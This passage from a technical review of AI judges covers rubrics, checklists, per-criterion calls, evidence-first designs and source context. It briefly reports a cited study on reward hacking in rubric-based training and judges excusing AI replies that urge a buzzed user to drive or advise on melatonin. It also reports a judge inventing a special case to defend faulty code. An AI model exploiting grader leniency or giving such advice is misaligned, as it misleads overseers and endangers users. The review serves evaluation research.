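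score = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *vᵢ* is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. When a criterion is about something to avoid, *vᵢ* is 1 if the response avoids it.

Suppose the product name and the character limit each have a weight of 3 and the "in advance" idea has a weight of 2. Response B satisfies the first two criteria and scores 6/8 = 0.75. Response A fails both, so it scores at most 2/8 = 0.25. If B's slogans were really 150 characters long, B should score 3/8 = 0.375, but a judge that relies on the heading would still give it 0.75.

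Some evaluations fail a response if it misses any criterion, so small errors in the checks add up. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) points out that ten checks, each wrongly failing 5% of correct outputs, will together pass only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of them, although no single check looks wrong. With a weighted sum, one wrong verdict among ten equally weighted criteria changes the score by only a tenth of the maximum.

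### Judges agree more

The best-supported benefit of checklists is higher agreement between judges. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced rating scales with yes-or-no questions for 12 judges, and average agreement between them rose by 0.45. In *OpenBioRQ*, the rank correlation between judges was 0.35 when they scored answers on a few abstract dimensions. It rose to 0.82 when they used a checklist that a model had written once for each question.

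With a rating scale, each judge has to decide what deserves a top mark. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* had three Claude models grade reports from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With a handwritten checklist, the judges passed between 95.8% and 100% of them.

Rubrics also make a judge more consistent with itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges changed their choice when two answers swapped places, and whether their preferences were impossible to rank, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When judges wrote their own rubric first, the first kind of inconsistency fell by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues think a judge without a rubric applies different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question.

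But judges can agree or be consistent without checking anything. A judge that always picks the longer answer would score perfectly on both of Feng and colleagues' measures, and twelve judges that all rely on the heading would agree about the length of the slogans. To learn more, we need to compare verdicts with the right answers.

### Accuracy depends on what the checklist asks

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six different ways and tested the checklists on eight judges. Without a checklist, each judge explained its reasoning and then gave a verdict. With one, it first answered every item with yes, no or "not applicable".

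On 885 pairs of responses, some of them designed to mislead judges, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. On 250 responses that people had rated from 1 to 5, half of the judges did worst with a basic checklist. The raters often disagreed about these responses, so it would have been hard for any method to show an improvement.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when a judge's ten verdicts on the same item were inconsistent. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type on the pairs, and in none on the ratings. This selective use saves effort, but it's a poor defence against lazy judging, because a judge that relies on the heading may pick B all ten times and so never get the checklist.

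*Rubrics Carry the Standard* found that, on the task tested, the content of the criteria decided the result, and having the judge answer them separately added almost nothing. Six handwritten checks passed 95.8% of correct reports as a yes-or-no list, 97.9% as a single paragraph applied as a whole, and 95.8% when the judge scored each check from 1 to 5. All three versions caught every flawed report. A checklist written by a model passed at most 4.2% of correct reports, whichever judge used it. Small errors can't explain a result that low, because even twelve checks with a 5% error rate each would pass 54%.

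### Human rubrics and model-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the source of the rubric matters. It used 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, for example because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Human experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each pair after seeing the instruction but not the responses. Each judge then chose a winner with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human one.

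| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

This is fairly strong evidence that a good rubric makes verdicts depend on the content. The experts hadn't seen the responses, so the rubric couldn't reveal which one was better. The judge had to apply the criteria to the text to find out, and on many of these pairs a preference for length or polish would have misled it. The result also suggests that these judges had mostly failed because they didn't know what to look for.

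The judges' own rubrics helped much less. In one example, a user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. One response asked for the rate, while the other assumed 3% and calculated a figure. The human rubric requires a response to notice the missing information. The model's rubric tests whether the arithmetic is right, so the judge rejected the response that asked for the rate and accepted the one that made it up. The judge may have checked the arithmetic carefully, but it should have checked whether each response noticed the missing rate.

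The same problem is worse on safety questions. Judges with model-written rubrics got 25–39% of these pairs right, compared with 89–95% for judges with human rubrics, which specify when to refuse. If a rubric doesn't require a refusal, a helpful answer to a dangerous request can meet every criterion.

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria in rubrics generated by five methods with human criteria. The methods recovered 26–54% of the human criteria, and 54–76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human list, though some of those may still be reasonable. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy was 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. With human criteria, its accuracy rose from 64.5% with two criteria to 72.7% with eight.

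### Recursive decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, try to fix model-written rubrics automatically. Their starting point is that a criterion satisfied by nearly every response can't help to choose between them. "Is the explanation clear?" might be true of both responses, while "Does it justify dividing by *n* − 1?" might be true of only one. Their method works as follows:

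1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter drops any criterion that favours an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. Another filter drops criteria that repeat existing ones.
4. The cycle continues until the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals.
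5. The method sets the weights so that criteria that tend to give the same result don't count several times over.

On one benchmark, this process increased the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20.

The last step matters because overlapping criteria add little information. Shen and colleagues treat each criterion as a vote for one of the two responses. Its edge, μ, is how strongly it leans towards the better response on average, and the rest of its vote is noise. Under certain assumptions, the probability of a wrong overall verdict is at most exp(−Ξ/2), where:

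Ξ = (*w*ᵀμ)² / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

Here *w* is the list of weights and Σ describes how much the noise varies and how strongly it is correlated between criteria. Suppose that *m* criteria have equal weights and edges, that the noise in each has variance σ², and that the noise in any two has correlation ρ. The formula then simplifies to:

Ξ = (μ²/σ²) × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Twenty criteria count as twenty independent ones if their noise is uncorrelated, but as only 20/10.5 = 1.9 if the correlation ρ between their noise is 0.5.

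Shen and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench, which has difficult problems in areas such as maths and coding, and on PPE, a large set of human preferences.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
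| Recursive, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Recursive, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

On JudgeBench, a rubric written from the prompt alone made both judges much worse, although similar rubrics had helped slightly on RubricBench. The choice of pairs probably explains the difference. RubricBench selects pairs whose appearance misleads judges, so almost anything that draws attention away from appearance helps. In JudgeBench, GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, so both may satisfy the same broad criteria and get the same score, leaving no winner.

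GPT-4o's largest gain on JudgeBench, from 42.9% to 66.8%, came when the rubric's author could see sample responses. Half of those samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. Parts of the right answer may have entered the criteria through the samples, in which case the rubric worked partly as a reference answer. Llama gained less from the samples and ended up slightly below its score with no rubric. The recursive steps improved accuracy in all four columns, so they seem to produce better criteria, though RubricBench's human rubrics suggest the criteria could be better still.

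### Looking for what isn't there

A list of criteria is especially useful for finding omissions, because missing content leaves nothing in the text for a judge to notice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this in clinical notes that an AI system drafts from a recorded consultation. They removed, added or altered a fact in accurate notes. The judge then scored the damaged note and the original against the transcript.

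Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the damaged note lower than the intact version for 79–94% of notes with added or altered content, but for only 50–63% of notes with an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Better wording, different criteria, a different answer format, voting and automatic prompt optimisation didn't make the judges usable for detecting omissions. These changes mostly affected how readily the judge flagged any note.

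The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then said whether the note contained each one. This replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?"

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence of calls that checks each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

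Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having the list and the rest to giving a definite verdict on each fact. This is probably the most direct evidence that a checklist can make a judge check, since the list identifies what to look for and the separate verdicts make the judge look for it. But the effect can be limited, as the better method still missed 63% of the damaged notes. Both methods failed when another part of the note restated the missing fact. For example, the diagnosis might mention a finding that no longer appears under the examination.

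### How reliable is a verdict on one criterion?

Even with a perfect rubric, a judge must still decide correctly whether each criterion is met. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, RuVerBench, to measure this. Each of its 2,458 items has one criterion, one AI output and a human label for whether the output meets the criterion. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 items, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and full records of a coding agent's work in the other 843, averaging 49,400 tokens.

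The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied and on unsatisfied criteria. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

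The best judges are about as accurate as the human annotators. However, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous, relied on missing information or combined several conditions. Judges are likely to do worse on a rubric that still contains such criteria.

Errors also add up over a rubric. If a judge is right about each criterion 94.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of 20 criteria right for only 0.947²⁰ ≈ 34% of responses. At 89.4% accuracy, it does so for about 11%.

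Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found two main types of error. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. In the other, it adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion, such as particular wording. In an example of the first type, a coding assistant had secret instructions to protect passwords and never to mention the instructions. A user asked for a password, and the assistant refused, citing the secret rule. The criterion asked whether the assistant avoided revealing its instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had revealed no passwords, even though it had revealed the rule.

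*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists similar errors. A judge may accept a criterion as met after finding only one of the two things it requires, or accept a general discussion when the criterion asks for three separately explained items. These errors look like lazy judging within a single criterion, because the judge stops at the first supporting evidence.

Some measurements suggest that judges wrongly accept criteria more often than they wrongly reject them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders used in training, cites results for a weak judge that wrongly accepted 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8% on medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. But the direction of the error depends on the judge and the task. Peng and colleagues found GPT-5.4 strict on coding records and more lenient on research reports, while Claude Opus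 4.7 was the reverse.

Telling a judge to be strict doesn't reliably help. A prompt that required the criteria to be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A majority vote over three to five runs helped somewhat. More runs added little, because voting removes random errors but not the errors a judge makes every time.

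### One criterion at a time or all together

A judge can receive each criterion in a separate call or the whole rubric in one. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, makes 15 separate calls for each response. Separate calls keep the judge from excusing failure on one criterion because of success on another, but the judge has to read the response 15 times.

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of putting several criteria in one call, using six judges and a fifth of their benchmark. On research reports, accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes for the better. On coding records, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The evidence in those records is spread over many steps, so each criterion may require its own search through a long text.

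Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that the length of the list matters even for ordinary conversations. Six judges decided whether the AI's side of 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Each judge saw the full list in one call and, in separate calls, each rule on its own.

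In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules, including that one.

Liao and colleagues call this multi-rule inconsistency. They code a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. Since breaking one rule is enough to break the ruleset, a judge is inconsistent when its verdict on the whole ruleset, *Y_C*, differs from its highest verdict on a separate rule:

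*Y_C* ≠ max *Yᵢ*

Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. We can't tell from these figures which verdict is wrong, because the conversations have no official right answers. Part of the increase may come from false alarms in the separate calls. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of the rules it saw alone, it would flag at least one of the 57 in about 68% of faultless conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷).

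Comparing individual rules is more informative, because false alarms can't accumulate across rules. Depending on the judge, 65–79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the full list than on their own, and almost all of these verdicts were more lenient in the full list. Some of this leniency may be sensible. Many of the largest changes involved style rules, such as "Be creative", and a judge that sees only that rule may fault a plain answer to a factual question. But judges also became more lenient about the rule to try to prevent imminent real-world harm.

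Liao and colleagues describe another case, in which a user who feels "a bit buzzed" asks about driving in place of a drunker friend, and the AI urges the user to drive. When gpt-oss-120B was given only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it flagged that the user would be driving while intoxicated. When it was given the full list of rules, it wrote, "It's encouraging safe behavior. Not violating."

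No study seems to have tested a required checklist as a remedy for lazy judging under that name. Liao and colleagues come closest, with one prompt that made the judge record a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict. Compared with asking only whether the conversation broke any rule, this prompt reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges (Olmo-3-32B, gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna) and increased it for two (Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5).

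A judge that must answer every question may still think little about each one. Gemma-4-31B, one of the judges, wrote an average of 1,600 tokens of reasoning about the full list, which is about 28 tokens per rule, or roughly one sentence. This fits the previous section's idea that judges examine each criterion less closely when they have many to consider, though reasoning length is only a rough sign of how much a judge checked.

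Rewriting the rules helped more reliably, at least for Gemma, the only judge Liao and colleagues tried it on. They had a model revise the list to remove ambiguities, and the two best versions added explicit priorities and exceptions. With these versions, 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% went from consistent to inconsistent. Before the revision, the judge may have been deciding for itself which rules could override others.

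### What separate calls cost

In this example, a judge grades a 3,000-token response against a rubric with 20 criteria. The task and instructions take 500 tokens, each criterion takes 40, and the judge writes 100 tokens about each. Asking about all the criteria in one call takes 3,000 + 500 + 20 × 40 = 4,300 input tokens. Asking about each criterion in a separate call takes 20 × (3,000 + 500 + 40) = 70,800. The output is 2,000 tokens either way. The table uses assumed prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

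| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 4,300 | 2.9 cents |
| Groups of five | 4 | 14,800 | 5.0 cents |
| One at a time | 20 | 70,800 | 16.2 cents |
| One at a time, with caching | 20 | 70,800 | 4.2 cents |

With caching, the provider stores the part of the prompt that the calls share and charges less to reuse it. The last row assumes that reused text costs a tenth of the normal price. For this to work, the response has to come before the criterion in the prompt. Separate calls then cost about one and a half times as much as a single call, instead of nearly six times. A judge that reasons at length before each answer would widen the gap again, because it produces more output in every call.

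For a 3,000-token response, separate calls with caching are cheap enough that there is little reason to judge all 20 criteria in one call. The choice is harder for a 49,400-token coding record. One call would cost about 12 cents and 20 separate calls about $2.02 without caching, but grouping did the most damage on this kind of material. A developer who can't afford a separate call for every criterion could reserve them for the criteria that matter most.

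### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

When a judge fills in a rubric and then gives its own overall verdict, the two can disagree. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, propose a measure called schematic adherence. Four judges compared pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict the overall verdict *o* from the five scores *f*:

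*o* = β₀ + β₁*f*₁ + … + β₅*f*₅ + error

Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in overall verdicts explained by this equation, or by a more flexible version if that fits better. A value of 1 would mean the five scores fully determine the verdict.

The scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning switched on. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained with reasoning and 87–91% without. Most of the five scores were also correlated above 0.93, so the judges were barely distinguishing between qualities as different as safety and style.

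A judge can follow its rubric and still have low adherence, because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the topic. The weights could therefore properly change from one question to the next, while the equation keeps them fixed. A judge that picks a winner by its style and then gives that response high marks on everything would have nearly perfect adherence without checking anything. These judges are also old models. The newer judges in Liao and colleagues' study almost always gave an overall verdict that followed from the rule verdicts in the same answer, and their leniency was already present in the verdicts on individual rules.

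Newer judges can still override a criterion when they have to weigh several. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the human rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that response B didn't provide one, then chose B for its better explanation.

Developers can have a program calculate the score from the individual verdicts, as *KWBench* does. This guarantees that the score follows from the criteria, but the judge may still not have checked them. Some systems therefore also require evidence for each item, such as the numbered sentences and quotations in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026). For a character limit, it is better to have a program count the characters.

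## Does it help to make the judge set out the evidence before the verdict?

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before. If a judge gives its verdict first, the reasons it writes afterwards can't have influenced that verdict. Setting out the evidence first allows it to influence the verdict, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Requiring a judge to write out its evidence before the verdict doesn't ensure that the evidence is accurate or that the verdict follows from it. Suppose a judge has to write down the length of every slogan before it chooses between the two sets of advertisements. It could invent the lengths, or it could count correctly and then ignore the lengths and choose the response with the better heading. A program can prevent both failures here by counting the characters and failing any slogan over 100, but most criteria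 are harder to turn into code. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to get judges to report accurate evidence and base their verdicts on it.

### Describing the images first

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, built a judge of text and images that works in a fixed order. Their reasoning is that a model pays less attention to an image the more text it has written since seeing it. A judge that writes a long comparison and scores at the end may by then be relying mostly on the text. MJ1 therefore works in five stages:

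1. It describes the images in the prompt and in both responses.
2. It splits each response into separate claims.
3. It marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with its descriptions.
4. It compares the responses on criteria for that type of task.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

With the photograph of the cat, the judge should record a black laptop in the first stage, and in the third it should catch the claim that the laptop is silver. However, both responses are already in the prompt when the judge writes its first description, so a false claim can still affect what it reports seeing.

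Kumar and colleagues first had an untrained Qwen model set out the evidence before its verdict, using 500 response pairs from each of two parts of the MMRB2 benchmark. Compared with letting the model reason freely, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller gain could easily be chance and even the larger one is uncertain.

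Kumar and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO. A judgment earned up to 0.2 points for following the format, one point for the right verdict and one for consistency. To test consistency, the training program swapped the two responses and changed the labels in the judge's notes to match. It then discarded the comparison and scores, and had the judge write them again from the swapped notes. The judgment earned the point if the judge still preferred the same response. Before they added this reward, the model chose response A about twice as often as B, although each was the better one equally often. Afterwards, it chose the two nearly equally often.

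The trained judge was right on 77.0% of MMRB2, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. That result reflects the fixed order, the training examples and all the rewards together, so it doesn't show how much the evidence stages contributed.

The consistency reward makes the verdict depend on something other than position, but a judge that always prefers the longer response would also earn it, just as it would pass Feng and colleagues' swap test. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, which they call "consistency theater", where the judge could write coherent notes that have nothing to do with the image. When they gave the untrained model images from other examples, its consistency fell and its accuracy dropped nearly to chance, so the model was using the images before training. The same test on the trained judge would show whether it still uses them.

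### Quotations that a program can check

RULERS, the system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, grades text against a human rubric and checks the evidence that the judge cites. It works in three phases:

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist and specifies what type of evidence each item needs. The system then locks the checklist and stores a hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change, so that it grades every text against the same version.
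2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the evidence meets the item's rule, for instance that a quotation really occurs in the text.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 examples that people have scored, converts the results into a final score on the human scale.

For each quality in the rubric, the program adds up the marks and divides by the highest possible total. If four items receive 2, 2, 1 and 0, the result is 5/8 = 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.625 × 5 = 4.125, which rounds to 4. The judge never chooses an overall score, so it can't override its own marks, but it can still quote a genuine sentence and give the item the wrong mark.

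The table shows how closely RULERS agreed with human scores when parts of the system were removed, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The last row shows a judge that gives one overall score, adjusted to the human scale in the same way as RULERS' scores.

| Version | Student essays | Summaries | English learners' essays | Text written from data |
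|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Without locked criteria | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Without evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Single overall score, adjusted | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Removing the evidence lowered agreement on all four datasets, but none of the drops clearly exceeded the statistical uncertainty. Without quotations, RULERS kept most of its advantage over the single score on the two essay datasets, so the advantage there must come mainly from the checklist and the way the system combines the marks. On the other two datasets, the advantage was small and disappeared without the evidence.

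Agreement with human scores doesn't measure whether a verdict is grounded in the evidence, though. Verified quotations also give readers something they can look up. A quotation check would have caught the special case that gpt-oss-20B invented when it defended a faulty program. However, it would have approved o3-mini's quotation of the heading "Under 100 Characters", which is genuine but doesn't show how long the slogans are.

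### When the verdict contradicts the evidence

A judge can also set out accurate evidence and then rule against it. *Cherry-pick Override* gives the example of a claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting". A panel of three judges ruled it "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96, even though "conflicting" was one of their options.

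The study then tested whether listing the evidence first helps. Each judge listed the evidence for and against a claim without giving a verdict. In a new conversation, it received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and then gave a verdict. The table shows how often judges took one side on about 150 claims labelled "conflicting", and how often they wrongly called a one-sided claim conflicting.

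| Judge | Wrongly took a side | After listing evidence | Wrongly said "conflicting" | After listing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 5% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 48% | 39% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 18% | 13% |

Three of the four judges gave one-sided verdicts less often after listing the evidence. But GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer wrong one-sided verdicts and 11 more wrong "conflicting" ones, which means much of its improvement came from using "conflicting" more freely. Only gpt-oss-120B improved without getting measurably worse in some other way.

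The remaining errors are hard to fix this way because the judges often listed evidence for the other side and still took a side. This happened in 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra took a side, and in 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. The lists typically included two opposing items, so the opposing evidence was usually more than a single stray remark.

Clear instructions made a bigger difference than the lists. The normal prompt explained in detail when to answer "conflicting" and gave three worked examples. When the prompt only named the four possible labels and briefly defined each, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of one-sided verdicts rose from 29% to 63%, and the other three judges also got worse. A judge may detect that the evidence is mixed and still need instructions on how to label it.

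Some of the one-sided verdicts may be defensible. When two reviewers independently labelled 20 claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with no claims in common. The percentages therefore measure how often verdicts differ from the dataset's labels, which people may dispute.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports a plainer contradiction. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, had a passage stating that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then gave "supported" as its verdict.

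They also gave ten judges from eight model families the same evidence for 293 claims. In 27 cases, about 1% of all verdicts, the verdict contradicted every passage that the judge had assessed with confidence. Eight of the ten judges did this at least once. Following the passages would have given the right label in 19 of the 27 cases.

The system caught these contradictions with rules that check the verdict against the judge's own assessments. One rule requires the judge to have confidently marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as the verdict. But when a verdict fails a rule, the system can only replace it with "not enough information". Across the ten judges, the rules replaced 114 verdicts. The original verdict was right in 57 of these cases, and the replacement was right in only 22. In the other 35, both were wrong.

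Pavlíček and colleagues separately tested another rule with the 9-billion-parameter judge. The rule flags a claim for a second review when the claim reports what someone said. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. One claim it flagged was "35% of revenue goes to states", because the program mistook the noun "states" for a verb.

### Letting a program derive the verdict

Instead of checking the judge's verdict afterwards, a program can work out the verdict from the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, by the same group, tests a procedure called the Tribunal that does this:

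1. Two calls to a language model, the advocate and the challenger, propose findings. Each finding quotes a passage and says whether it supports or refutes the claim.
2. A program checks that every quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. A third call, the auditor, reads the quotations without knowing which side they were meant to support. It decides what each one establishes.
4. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposed one and no other rule blocks it.
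5. If all the admitted findings point the same way, the program rules that way. If they conflict and nothing resolves the conflict, it rules "conflicting". If it has admitted none, it gives no verdict.

The researchers compared the Tribunal with simpler procedures on 300 claims. Every result in the table comes from the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, given the same evidence. A definite ruling is any verdict other than "not enough information".

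| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Definite rulings | Share of those correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Majority of five judgments | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Single judge, replaced when the Tribunal rules | 195 | – | – | about 21,000 |

The Tribunal's rulings were hardly more accurate than the single judge's, and it gave no ruling on almost half of the claims. The comparison puts the Tribunal at some disadvantage, because 45 of the claims are labelled "conflicting", a verdict its rules almost never produce. Using the Tribunal only to overrule the judge avoids both problems. That combination did about as well as asking the same judge five times, at a similar cost, but it replaced seven correct verdicts with wrong ones.

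The Tribunal guarantees that the verdict follows from genuine quotations, but not that they are relevant. In one test, the researchers removed the relevant evidence for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, leaving only passages about other claims. One of these said that a statement came from "A prank website called React 365". The advocate and the challenger both quoted it as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed. Because the quotation was genuine, the program ruled the claim refuted. With the relevant evidence removed, the Tribunal still ruled on 38 of the 300 claims, compared with 43 for the single judge.

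Fixed rules can also block good evidence. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three single judges refuted the claim, but all six versions of the Tribunal declined to rule. In one version, the advocate, the challenger and the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but the program discarded their finding because the claim didn't state a period.

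The auditor does most of the judging in this procedure. Versions that shared an auditor reached the same outcome on 85–95% of claims, even when different models proposed the findings. Making the verdict depend on findings therefore narrows the question of lazy judging to whether the auditor has really compared each quotation with the claim. In an earlier trial, the Tribunal corrected three of the judge's verdicts, but two of those corrections rested on faulty reasoning.

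### What the judge needs to see

The React 365 case shows how much these procedures depend on having the right material. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), a different group from the one behind MJ1, tested this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* by changing what a judge sees.

In one of their examples, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When also given the passages, it pointed out that the first one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

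Using a better judge didn't make up for missing source documents. Three judges were tested on 1,100 claims, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5–58.7% without the source documents and 77.5–79.5% with them.

Giving a judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in answers that human annotators had already marked. In some runs, they replaced the source with one of similar length from another question.

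| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Another question's source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The right source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

The wrong source contains no information about the errors. The judge appeared to find more of them because it complained more, and some of the extra complaints happened to match real errors. The increase from 12.4 to 20.9 is approximate because the 12.4 comes from a larger set of error-free answers.

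The judge found almost as many errors when it saw only a small part of the right source. In another experiment, with a stricter definition of an error, it found 92.7% of the errors with the full source and 90.8% with only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

Kumar and colleagues also tested two ways of making the judge write out evidence. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88, while the share of errors found fell by only half a point. Having the judge restate the source before judging lowered accuracy on summaries of long documents from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. Restating the grading instructions at the same length lowered accuracy even more, so the extra text itself may have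 been part of the problem. Unlike a citation, a restatement doesn't tie evidence to a particular complaint, so the judge still has to make that comparison.

A correct reference answer can mislead a judge too, if the task allows many good answers. On news summaries, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it saw only the article, and 70% when it also saw a good summary written by a person. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported, even if the article supported it. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer, as it did in Krumdick and colleagues' study.

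Mistaken complaints do further harm if a model acts on them. In one experiment, models' first responses met 84% of the requirements in a set of tasks. After models revised their responses using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the requirements, this fell to 70%. Models that were told to revise without feedback reached 87%.

These results come from particular datasets, and most rest on one or two judges. The theory behind them also predicted poorly. Kumar and colleagues tested 81 predictions they had written down in advance, and 32 met the standard they had set.

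### Solving the task before reading the answer

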